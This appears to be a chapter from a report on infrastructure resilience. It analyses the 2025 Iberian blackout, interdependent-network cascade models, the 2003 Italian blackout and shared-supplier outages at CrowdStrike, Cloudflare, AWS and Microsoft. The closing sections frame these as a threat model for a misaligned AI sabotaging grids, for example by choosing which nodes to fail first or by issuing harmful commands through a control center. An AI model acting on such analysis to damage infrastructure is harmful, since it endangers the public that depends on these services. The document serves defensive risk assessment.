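Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. The collapse took 27 seconds from the Granada failure to the loss of the last link. Automatic defenses cut off customers as intended, but *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the final report, says they were designed mainly for shortages of generation. Cutting demand does not correct high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that it can raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less power.

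### Large plants and rooftop panels

Spanish rules let renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when a solar plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, regardless of the voltage. Conventional power stations had to help control voltage, but Power Magazine reports that several large ones reached the required level less than 75 percent of the time.

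Safety margins were also thin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe uses a ceiling of 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The panel found that some disconnected below their required limits, or disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

The plants had different locations and owners, but some shared connections to the grid. The Granada transformer linked several solar and wind facilities to the main grid, so when its protective equipment tripped, it disconnected them all at once. EPRI, a US research institute, notes that many Spanish renewable plants connect through collector substations run by third parties, and that overvoltage protection disconnected such substations during the cascade. Counting generators or owners would not reveal these shared connections.

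Neither the national grid operator nor most local ones could monitor or control rooftop solar systems. pv magazine reports that local distribution companies had no actual output data for generators below 1 MW, so two makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered aggregate figures, which showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. An operator looking at the 317 MW rise in net demand could not have told whether people were using more electricity or panels had stopped supplying it.

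The panel still can't fully separate the two. Even if rooftop systems caused the whole rise, they would account for about an eighth of the more than 2.5 GW lost by 12:33:18. Adding the 208 MW from other small wind and solar sites brings the share to about a fifth. Small generators therefore contributed to the cascade, but most of the loss came from larger plants.

The risk was already known. After a disturbance in 2021 separated Iberia from the European grid, ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, wrote in a report that it was essential to avoid such disconnections on local grids. DSO Entity (2026), which represents Europe's distribution companies, stresses that local grids also help keep voltage stable. DSO Entity has an interest in that conclusion, but the panel's findings don't contradict it.

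### Telephones and restoration

The blackout soon disrupted other services. *Future-Proofing GB's Power System*, by the British system operator NESO, lists failures of mobile networks, internet services, traffic lights, cash machines and electronic payments. Hospitals relied on backup generators. Voice communication also failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working. Staff coordinating the restart could therefore lose contact with one another. The panel recommended backup communications that last at least 24 hours and do not depend on public networks.

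Operators restore a grid by starting some power stations without outside electricity, called a black start, or by bringing in power from a working neighboring grid. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and later added black starts. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and connected to Spain later (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Several attempts to rebuild parts of the Spanish grid from local plants failed, and operators had to re-energize those regions from neighboring ones.

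Dispersed generation made restoring power harder. Operators restarting a small section of grid have to balance supply and demand, but renewable plants they could not control fed power into these sections and made them unstable. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. The panel's co-chair, Klaus Kaschnitz, called the recovery "quite rapid" (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*). But Spain's competition regulator faulted the national operator's coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

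Spain's foreign links disconnected during the collapse, which kept the failure from spreading, and later helped the country recover. France lost only about 7 MW of demand, although one of its nuclear plants disconnected. Links to neighbors can thus protect a grid if they disconnect quickly in a crisis and reconnect afterward.

### How much to blame on dispersion

Dispersion contributed directly to three of these problems: operators could not see the small generators, could not control them, and had trouble restarting the grid around them. It also affected the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that local solar power meets local demand, so transmission lines carry less power and their voltage rises. That would happen on any sunny day, and operators can plan for it.

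The fixed proportion of reactive power, the manual reactors, the narrow voltage margin and the early disconnections were failures of rules and settings. A grid with a few very large solar plants could have had the same failures. UKERC notes that renewable plants were able to help control voltage but nobody required them to. Spain has begun to change this. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 15 GW of renewable capacity could provide this service, about 46 percent of the eligible capacity.

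The panel's simulations showed that Iberia would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, which heavy spinning machines provide and which slows changes in a grid's frequency. More capacity to absorb reactive power, however, could have stopped the cascade. Blaming renewables for having too few of these machines is therefore harder to defend. A wider study in the journal *Joule* simulated the European grid at emission levels from today's down to zero. According to SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026), the study found that the risk of blackouts could grow, but that spending 1.1 to 2.5 billion euros a year on stability and transmission could reduce it. This would raise Europe's current spending on its electricity system by about 2 percent.

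Companies still dispute who was responsible, a question the panel had no mandate to settle. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says its planning assumed that every generator would meet its legal obligations. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of the large utilities' association blames the operator for running the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and for not correcting a known weakness. EPRI's review, which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, likewise finds that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled than on any other day of 2025. EPRI also doubts that the operators had resolved the oscillations, which the panel says they had calmed. These accounts are partly compatible, since too few power stations may have been running and some of those may have done too little to control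 voltage.

The panel could not determine why some generators disconnected, and because several plant owners had no fault records, some technical questions may never be answered.

Spain's collapse was an accident, so it doesn't show how easily a misaligned AI could enter a grid's systems or whether it could cause a similar collapse. The panel concluded that none of the weaknesses would have caused the collapse alone, and Spain has since corrected some of them. The recovery time of about 16 hours is also not a reliable estimate for an attack, because nobody was working against the crews who restored power.

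The blackout shows that the damage an AI could do may extend well beyond the systems it can enter. Plants with different owners stopped within seconds of one another because they all responded to the same voltage. This shared condition is part of *q* in the formula for redundant routes, so adding more plants with the same settings would not reduce *q*. Separate ownership would have helped more if the plants could have stayed connected through the voltage spike.

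The panel's remedies involve a security trade-off. Automatic reactors would respond faster than people, and real-time monitoring of small generators would let operators notice trouble sooner. Rooftop systems could be set to ride out high voltage without a central controller. Controlling those systems remotely would help operators more during a restart, but it would also let an intruder, or an AI that the operator had put in charge, command many of them at once.

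## How failure passes between power and communication networks

A grid operator that controls generators remotely needs a communication network, and that network usually needs electricity from the same grid. Two networks are interdependent when nodes in each need nodes in the other to work. A failure in one can then stop undamaged parts of the other, even though both may have many sites and owners. An AI with access to only one network might therefore be able to stop service in both.

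### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2009) presents the best-known model of how failure passes between networks. It has two networks with the same number of nodes, which can stand for power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component (the largest connected group of nodes) of its own network.

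The cascade starts when some power stations fail. Their partner computers fail with them, which may break the communication network into fragments. Every computer outside the largest fragment then stops working, and so does the station that depends on it. These station failures may split the power network too. The process repeats until no more nodes fail, and the surviving nodes form a single group that is connected in both networks.

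Five power stations and five computers are enough to show how failure passes between the two networks. Each station and the computer with the same number depend on each other. Power lines join the stations in a ring, in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Computer 1 has links to computers 2 and 3, and computer 3 also has links to computers 4 and 5.

If station 1 fails, the other four stations are still connected. But computer 1 loses power, and computer 2 loses its only link. Computer 2 stops, which shuts down station 2 and separates station 3 from stations 4 and 5. Station 3 stops next, followed by computer 3, and computers 4 and 5 can no longer reach each other. If the stations did not need the computers, stations 2 to 5 would keep working.

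### Why the collapse is sudden

A random network with an average degree of four can lose 75 percent of its nodes before it breaks up. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that two interdependent random networks with the same average degree ⟨*k*⟩ collapse unless at least a fraction 2.4554/⟨*k*⟩ of the nodes survive the first loss. With an average degree of four, that fraction is 0.614, so the pair collapses after losing only about 39 percent of its nodes.

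The equations behind this result are short. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the first loss, and *P* the fraction still working at the end. In a random network with average degree *k*, the chance that a node has a link to the working group is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>. A node in a single network has to survive the first loss and have such a link, so

*P* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>).

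A node in an interdependent pair needs a link to the working group in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other. The condition therefore applies twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>)².

When *P* is small, the right side of the first equation is close to *pkP*, so halving the working group halves the support it provides. A very small group can therefore sustain itself, and a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as its losses grow. The right side of the second equation is close to *pk*²*P*², so halving the group cuts its support to a quarter, and a small group cannot sustain itself.

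For coupled networks with an average degree of four, the threshold is an initial loss of about 39 percent of the nodes. At that threshold, about 31 percent of the original nodes keep working, which is the smallest group that can sustain itself, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves none. A single network that lost the same 39 percent would still have about 54 percent of its original nodes in the giant component.

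The collapse may not be obvious while it is happening. If 40 percent of the nodes fail, just past the threshold, the model's equations predict that 53 percent will be working after the first round, 34 percent after the fifth, 27 percent after the tenth and none after the fifteenth. The review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows simulations of 128,000 nodes in which the number of working nodes hardly changes for many rounds and then drops to zero. An operator could mistake that plateau for a recovery. The model does not specify how long a round lasts, so operators cannot use it to estimate how long they would have to respond.

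### Hubs with weak partners

Buldyrev and colleagues found that interdependent networks are more vulnerable to random failures when the number of links varies more from node to node. Among pairs of networks with an average of four links per node, those with large hubs broke up after smaller random losses than those in which every node had the same number of links. In a single network, by contrast, a few large hubs protect against random failures.

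One reason is that a hub fails when its partner fails, however many links the hub has. In the earlier network of 200 hubs and 9,800 small nodes with two links each, a hub with a randomly chosen partner has a 98 percent chance of depending on a small node. The other reason is that, for a given average number of links per node, large hubs leave fewer links for the other nodes, which makes those nodes easier to cut off.

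This result depends on partners being chosen at random. In real infrastructure, a large substation may well get its instructions through a large communication center, which should make the disadvantage smaller. Still, defending the hubs in one network would achieve less than the earlier results suggest if their partners in the other network were undefended.

### Weaker coupling

Few real systems depend on each other completely. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) changed the model so that only a fraction of the nodes in each network needed a partner. They found that reducing this fraction, which they called the coupling strength, makes the collapse gradual.

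Suppose every computer needs a power station but only some stations need a computer. If both networks are random and have the same average number of links per node, the collapse becomes gradual once fewer than about 21 percent of the stations need a computer. Failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but each additional loss does limited extra harm. At that threshold, with an average of four links per node, the communication network falls apart when 54 percent of the stations fail initially, compared with 39 percent when every station needs a computer. About 20 percent of the stations are still working after the failures have spread.

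Operators can reduce the coupling between power and communication networks without changing how they are connected. Havlin and colleagues give the example of emergency power supplies, which let some servers keep running when the local power station shuts down. Power stations also depend less on the communication network if they can run safely for a while without instructions.

The benefit may be smaller for networks whose links join only nearby places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied two square lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbors. Any amount of coupling between them made the collapse abrupt. A single lattice broke up after losing about 41 percent of its nodes, and a fully coupled pair after about 17 percent. Power grids are neither lattices nor random graphs, but they somewhat resemble lattices because long lines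 are expensive. Backup power would still let a pair of networks tolerate larger losses, but it might not give operators the warning that a gradual collapse provides.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

Papers on interdependent networks often begin with the blackout that hit Italy on September 28, 2003. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power and communication networks. In *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2013) describe a loop in which power failures shut down communication switches, and substations then failed because they had lost their control signals. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) gives the same explanation.

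UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official investigation published by the association of continental Europe's grid operators, gives a different account. The trouble began in Switzerland at 3:01 a.m., when current jumped from a heavily loaded line to a tree and the line disconnected. Operators could not reconnect it because the flow of power into Italy had created too large an electrical difference between the line's two ends. A second Swiss line took over much of the load, which it could carry safely for about 15 minutes.

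At 3:11 the Swiss coordination center, ETRANS, phoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to import 300 MW less. GRTN had done so by 3:21, but the reduction was too small. The second line sagged into a tree at 3:25, and within about 12 seconds the remaining lines into Italy had disconnected.

Italy had lost about 6,600 MW of imports. Voltage in the north had fallen sharply during the separation, and generators began to disconnect, which removed another 7,500 MW. Automatic equipment cut about 10,900 MW of demand, and other automatic responses made up 1,400 MW. That left a shortage of at least 1,900 MW. The grid's frequency kept falling until the remaining generators disconnected to prevent damage, two and a half minutes after Italy's grid had separated from its neighbors.

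The report's four root causes are the attempt to reconnect the first line, the operators' lack of urgency, the unstable voltage and, possibly, poor tree cutting. None is a failure of the communication network. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) likewise attributes the collapse to the sudden loss of imports and to automatic cuts in demand that were too small. Switzerland's energy office, SFOE, disagreed with UCTE's interim report and blamed a slow Italian response, but their dispute was about operators and electricity trading.

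UCTE also compares the blackout with an incident in May 1993, when most of the Italian grid separated from the rest of Europe with a shortage of about 4,100 MW. The grid survived, and UCTE says the main difference was that the 1993 separation had not made it unstable. This further supports an electrical explanation.

The communication failures that UCTE describes occurred during the restoration. The national control center lost data from the Florence area and northern Rome from 6:31 a.m. until 1:17 p.m. because a telecommunications company's network was unavailable. It later lost data from the Naples and Palermo areas as well. Staff had to travel to substations and operate equipment by hand on instructions from the control room. UCTE says that the first outage had little effect on the restoration time, but that the later ones further complicated the work in the center and south. Power did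 not return to the whole country until 9:40 p.m.

The network theorists are therefore right that the two systems affected each other, but their central claim, that failures passing back and forth caused the collapse, is weaker. The grid collapsed in minutes for electrical reasons, and communication problems then made recovery harder, as also happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025. A map in the review by Havlin and colleagues shows the failure of one power station spreading to more than half of the Italian system. The map shows a run of the model on the layout of the Italian networks, with each server assigned to the nearest station, and does not reconstruct the 2003 blackout.

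Better communication between people might have prevented the collapse. ETRANS says it told GRTN about the failed line and the overload, while GRTN says it heard only the request to reduce imports. Neither gave the investigators a recording. UCTE concluded that GRTN could have made the grid secure again by turning off pumps at Italian storage plants, which would have taken about five minutes.

The blackout is weak evidence for the model, but the model could still apply to a grid that relied more on continuous remote control than Italy's did in 2003.

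### Whether more coupling helps

In the two-network model, linking a power grid to a communication network can only do harm, because the link gives each node another way to fail and no benefit. Real operators connect grids to communication networks to detect and correct overloads. During the North American blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people, operators in Ohio took no action because poor monitoring left them unaware that they had lost several lines.

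*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included the benefit of using communication to control the grid. Its model of the Polish grid had 2,383 nodes and calculated how power would shift when parts failed. The communication network was a copy of the grid with 10 percent of the links rewired. If a power node had a working connection to the control center, the center could measure its condition and adjust its supply or demand. Every simulated minute, the center looked for the smallest cuts that would remove the overloads.

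They compared three versions of this "smart grid" with a version of the two-network model, after random failures of 5 percent of the nodes:

| Version | Communication node that loses local power | Power node that loses communication | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-network model | Fails | Fails | Harmful |
| Ideal smart grid | Keeps working on batteries | Keeps running without central control | Helpful |
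| Non-ideal smart grid | May fail, depending on how much local power is cut | Keeps running without central control | Helpful |
| Vulnerable smart grid | May fail, depending on how much local power is cut | Stops supplying and using power at once | Harmful |

The non-ideal and vulnerable versions differ only in what happens to a power node that loses communication. More coupling makes large blackouts less likely in the non-ideal version, where the node keeps running, even when some communication nodes lose power, but more likely in the vulnerable version, where the node stops at once. Korkali and colleagues call the vulnerable version's assumption extreme and say that industry standards are meant to prevent such shutdowns. They conclude that full coupling protects best when operators design the system well.

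The control center in these simulations is very capable, though, because it finds the best response within its simplified power equations and the equipment carries out its instructions. The equations also leave out voltage, which was central to the blackouts in Italy and Iberia. Korkali and colleagues make a strong case that the original model is misleading about power grids, but their figures probably overstate how much control would help in a real emergency.

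Korkali and colleagues also found that networks with large hubs were the most robust of the five types they tested, even in the two-network model. This seems to contradict Buldyrev and colleagues. The likely explanation is that Korkali's communication networks were near-copies of the power networks, so most hubs were paired with other hubs.

In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) found that a moderate amount of coupling between two networks was best for suppressing cascades. Their model drops grains of sand, which represent load, on the networks' nodes. A node with more grains than it can hold passes them to its neighbors, which may then overflow too. Links between the networks let each take some of the other's excess.

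The chance that a cascade would affect more than half of a network fell by about 70 percent when the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05 percent to 7.5 percent. Beyond some point, more links raised that chance again, because they let in more load from the neighboring network and increased the total load that the system could hold and later release. The links that protected each network from large cascades also made small ones more common and allowed larger cascades across the whole system.

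This finding does not settle the argument between Buldyrev and Korkali, because it concerns a different kind of link. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) distinguishes links that let networks complement each other from links through which one network supplies something the other needs. Brummitt and colleagues studied the first kind, using the layouts of two neighboring US power grids as an example. Their result is more relevant to whether national grids should connect to one another than to whether a grid should rely on remote control. It also shows that when the two networks differ, for example in capacity, their owners' interests conflict, because no single number of links is best for both.

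### More detail, different answers

Adding detail to a model does not necessarily make its results more reassuring. *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues, 2015) gives the nodes separate roles. Its power network has generators, transmission substations and distribution substations, and its communication network has control centers and relays. A power node needs a path to a generator, a working control center and a relay that can reach that center.

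In one example from Sturaro and colleagues, the loss of a single distribution substation cuts power to a relay. A transmission substation that received instructions through that relay then fails, and a generator loses its connection to the grid. Further failures follow in both networks. An earlier model left out the need for a relay, and in that model the damage ended with the relay. In tests that included the layouts of Minnesota's power and communication networks, Sturaro and colleagues found that simpler models severely underestimated cascades.

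Their model represents the roles of nodes more realistically than it represents what happens when communication fails. As in Korkali's vulnerable smart grid, a power node stops working as soon as it can no longer be controlled. The model also leaves out how current shifts between lines, and its control centers cannot stop a cascade. It is good evidence that simple maps miss important dependencies, but weaker evidence about how large the resulting blackouts would be.

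Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, combined this pessimistic assumption with power flows and active control. They argue that a node without communication is likely to fail when the grid is already under stress. When they considered only the connections in their simulated networks of 500 nodes, a large group appeared to survive until about half the nodes had failed. When they added power flows, no large group survived a failure of any size.

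They then tried to limit the damage by cutting demand. A simple policy that only removed overloads helped with small failures but failed when more than 10 percent of the network was lost. Some of the power it cut had supplied the communication nodes that controlled the generators, so it caused new failures.

A better policy first identified the nodes that had lost every connection they needed and could not be saved, then adjusted supply and demand so that no line was overloaded and every remaining communication node had enough power. For many kinds of failure, this policy kept power delivery close to the best possible. The communication network in the simple policy's test needed only one ten-thousandth of the total demand, so giving it priority should take very little power from other customers. However, this policy's control center, like Korkali's, had accurate information and could act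 before protective equipment disconnected the generators.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about whether communication does anything useful and whether equipment can run without it. More coupling is likely to reduce accidental blackouts if communication nodes have backup power, equipment keeps running safely when it loses contact, and operators use the connection to correct overloads. Otherwise, the pessimistic models are the better guide. A grid can meet these conditions in one region but not in another, especially if the regions have different owners.

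Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled which description fits real infrastructure. The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) still reports that an intermediate number of connections limits large cascades best. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that maps of connections alone can mislead, because failures also spread when one system loses something it needs from the other, such as electricity or control signals. Its model allows parts to run at a reduced level, which is closer to how real equipment behaves than treating each part as either working or failed.

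Shreedhar's *Blackouts and Byteouts* describes a study using data about real internet exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to one another. Many exchange points share a building, so the loss of a few critical parts of the power network could stop several of them. The study does not establish how much service users would lose, since that depends on where the traffic goes next.

### When the first loss is deliberate

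Most of these results assume that the first failures are random. A misaligned AI could choose them, and the published work on chosen failures is mainly about how hard it is to choose them. Parandehgheibi and Modiano looked for the smallest number of nodes whose loss would stop every substation and communication router in a pair of networks. In one small example, losing a single substation was enough, though it would not have cut off any other substation if the grid had not depended on communication.

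The difficulty of finding the smallest set depends on the direction of the dependencies. Under one-way dependence, the router that a substation powers need not be the router that controls it. Parandehgheibi and Modiano proved that the problem is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Under two-way dependence, each link carries both power and control, and an efficient method exists for the simple networks they studied. Nguyen and others proved that it is also hard to choose a limited number of power nodes to do the most damage, as Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017) describe in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*.

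The difficulty of finding the smallest possible set offers little protection, because an adversary doesn't need the smallest one. In Parandehgheibi and Modiano's tests on small networks, approximate methods found sets that were nearly as small. Getting an accurate map is probably a larger obstacle, especially since owners in different industries may not have told one another which router serves which substation.

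Defenders can use the same research. The size of the smallest set measures how robust a design is, and the nodes in it are obvious candidates for backup power. Two-way dependence is easier to analyze and can also be safer. In Parandehgheibi and Modiano's simplest case, every substation has a direct line to a generator and every router has a direct line to a control center. A failure then passes between the networks only once under two-way dependence, but can pass back and forth many times under one-way dependence. This advantage may not hold in larger grids. In Buldyrev's model, dependence is also two-way, but failures go through many rounds because each network breaks into fragments.

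None of these papers reliably estimates how much more harm would result from deliberately causing the first failure in a real pair of networks. In single grids, informed attacks did much more harm than random failures, and a second network gives an informed attacker more targets to choose from. Estimates based on random failures therefore probably understate the harm a misaligned AI could do.

The models also leave out the possibility that a control center under an AI's influence could keep working and send harmful instructions. Their communication nodes only work, fail or, in the 2026 model, run at a reduced level. The full coupling that was safest in Korkali's simulations would give such an AI the most control over supply and demand. Batteries protect a grid against losing contact with its control center, but they would also allow the harmful instructions to keep reaching the grid.

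## Shared software and suppliers behind separate services

Two services that don't depend on each other can still fail at the same time because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The services might share an operating system, a cloud provider or an AI model. Maps of cables and power lines usually omit these, so owners may not learn what their services share until it fails.

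### The monoculture debate

In 2003, nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems. Seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that this exposed most of the world's computers to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They compared this uniformity to monoculture in farming and saw no remedy except to avoid it. According to a summary by EDRi, a European digital rights group, they also wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Geer's employer, the security company @stake, fired him over the report, saying he had published it without the company's approval.

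Schneier, one of his co-authors, later explained the argument with the Irish potato famine. Irish farmers planted a single variety, and a single rot killed it, while South American farmers traditionally grew many varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate (Schneier, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010).

Critics replied that diversity requires more money and skill. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) questions whether an organization's staff could secure eight web servers and five databases as well as one of each, because security specialists are scarce. It also argues that programmers who spend thousands of hours removing flaws from one product are a better defense than random variation between products. Both points are reasonable, but the first concerns diversity inside one organization. If a bank runs only product A and a hospital runs only product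 B, each has one product to learn, and a flaw in A doesn't disable the hospital's systems.

Organizations that run separate services have little reason to choose different software from one another. Picker's *Cyber Security* (2004), a law and economics paper that considers both isolation and diversity, begins with an attack in which thousands of hijacked home computers cut people off from the websites of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Most of the harm fell on people other than the computers' owners. Similarly, a hospital that picks the most popular product gets trained staff and good support, while much of the risk it adds falls on others. Geer himself conceded in a 2004 debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, that moving away from a monoculture would be "neither cheap nor easy".

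### Seven sites and one flaw

Suppose a service runs at seven sites with seven owners and stops if four or more sites fail. Each site fails with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that the service stops is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27 percent. The first term covers exactly four failures, which can happen in 35 ways, and the others cover five, six and seven.

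Now suppose that all seven sites run the same program, and that with a probability of 0.02 it has a flaw that stops every site at once. The chance that the service stops becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percent, which is eight times as high. As with redundant routes, adding sites cannot bring the risk below the chance of the shared flaw, which is 2 percent here.

The owners could use different programs instead. The table assumes that each program has the same chance of a fatal flaw and that the flaws are independent. The last column raises that chance to 20 percent to represent an adversary that actively searches for flaws.

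| Programs in use | Service stops, 2% chance of a flaw | Service stops, 20% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One at all seven sites | 2.3% | 20% |
| Two, at four and three sites | 2.9% | 26% |
| Three, at three, two and two sites | 1.3% | 17% |
| Seven, one at each site | 0.5% | 10% |

Two programs are worse than one here because a flaw in the program at four sites can still stop the service, and a flaw in the other leaves the service one ordinary breakdown away from stopping. Adding programs starts to help once no single program runs at enough sites to stop the service. Seven programs cut the accidental risk by more than three quarters but only halve the risk from an adversary that finds flaws ten times as often. If exploiting a flaw at one site were enough for the adversary's purposes, each extra program would give it another place to look for flaws.

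### One file on every machine

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a small file for CrowdStrike's program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. According to SecurityWeek, the company had checked the file against a different set of inputs from the one the program received. The mismatch made the program read memory out of bounds, and CrowdStrike had no test that would have caught it.

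The computers belonged to organizations around the world, but all of them had let one supplier, CrowdStrike, change what ran on their machines. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99 percent of what it had been before, a difference within the normal weekly variation (CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

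Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions that made a routine query return duplicate entries. The results went into a file used to distinguish bots from human visitors. The traffic-handling program normally used about 60 entries from this file and had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the program failed on machines across the network.

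Cloudflare sends out this file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly, so the fault spread before anybody could examine it. The failures began at 11:20 UTC, engineers had most traffic flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Many customers could not log in to their control panels during the outage because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

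A second program that fails differently can be useful even if it has the same bad input. Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its software, and those who happened to still be on the old version saw no errors. The old version could not use the bad file properly either, and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. This caused websites that blocked suspected bots to turn away real people, but did not affect websites that ignored the score. At 13:05, before they had found the cause, engineers reduced the damage by moving two of the company's own services back to the old version.

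### Hidden dependence on one region

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, divides its data centers into regions, and each region into several availability zones that are meant to fail separately. Late on October 19, 2025, the Northern Virginia region's address for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, disappeared from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes this to an unlucky interaction between redundant copies of one program.

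The program installs lists of addresses in the directory, and AWS runs three copies of it in three zones so that losing a zone doesn't stop the updates. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it was still installing an old list, a second copy finished installing a much newer one and began deleting outdated lists. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with the old one, because it had checked the list's age only at the start. The second copy deleted the old list, as designed, which removed every address for the database. None of the copies could repair the directory entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. This failure could not have happened in the same way with only one copy.

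Engineers restored the directory in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers depended on the database and had lost its record of many servers. When it tried to register them all again, the registrations expired faster than it could complete them, and AWS had no established procedure for this. BetaNews' *2025's biggest internet outages and what caused them* counts more than 17 million user reports about Amazon's services and the platforms that depended on them.

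Some services in other regions depended on Virginia. Some customers elsewhere could not sign in to their AWS control panels. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region with one type of login, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia. Redshift users with local accounts in other regions were unaffected. Virtual servers already running in Virginia kept running, since only starting or changing one required the failed system. Customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

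AWS afterward disabled the address-updating programs worldwide until it could fix them. Its other regions had their own buildings and equipment but had evidently been running the same programs.

Separate locations still help protect against physical damage. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers moved their work to other Amazon sites (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). That October, a cable fault cut power to one of the three zones in Google's London region, disrupting banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours. An application designed to run in several zones can often survive losing one. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft each had outages across several regions in 2025, which probably stopped even applications whose owners had prepared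 a second region.

Using a different supplier protects against more kinds of failure. When cable damage caused a power outage in the US Virgin Islands in March 2026, traffic at one internet provider fell almost to zero. Other providers kept working, so traffic fell by only 60 percent across St. Thomas and 40 percent across St. Croix, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

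However, owners can only arrange a backup for a supplier they know about. In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from the network. Users might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source of the problem, according to an analysis by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, cited by CRN. The services' owners probably first looked for the fault in their own systems.

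### Spare servers with the same flaw

A Microsoft outage in 2026 combined a shared software flaw with a cascade of overloads. On November 12, the company's email service, Exchange Online, stopped working for most of its users. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect that made its gateway servers, which handle incoming connections, freeze under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers could have handled all three together without the defect.

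When a gateway froze, the service automatically sent its traffic to the others, which had the same defect and froze under the extra load. CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-hit locations were handling less than half their usual traffic, and within an hour Exchange traffic had fallen by 84 percent. Users' devices kept trying to reconnect, making up to 68 percent more attempts than normal, which threatened to overwhelm each server that came back. Recovery did not begin for nearly 18 hours.

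In Motter and Lai's model of overloads, more spare capacity makes a cascade less likely. Spare capacity would have helped here too, by keeping each server below the load that triggered the defect. But having dozens of locations gave much less protection than one might expect, because every gateway could freeze in the same way.

Microsoft says the outage disrupted services beyond email, including Teams, its file storage services and its security product Defender. An organization that had all of these from Microsoft could have lost its email, its chat and some of its security tools at once, which would be a serious handicap during an attack. Haranas reports that affected customers included police departments, governments and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The defect was specific to the configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from standard Windows installations.

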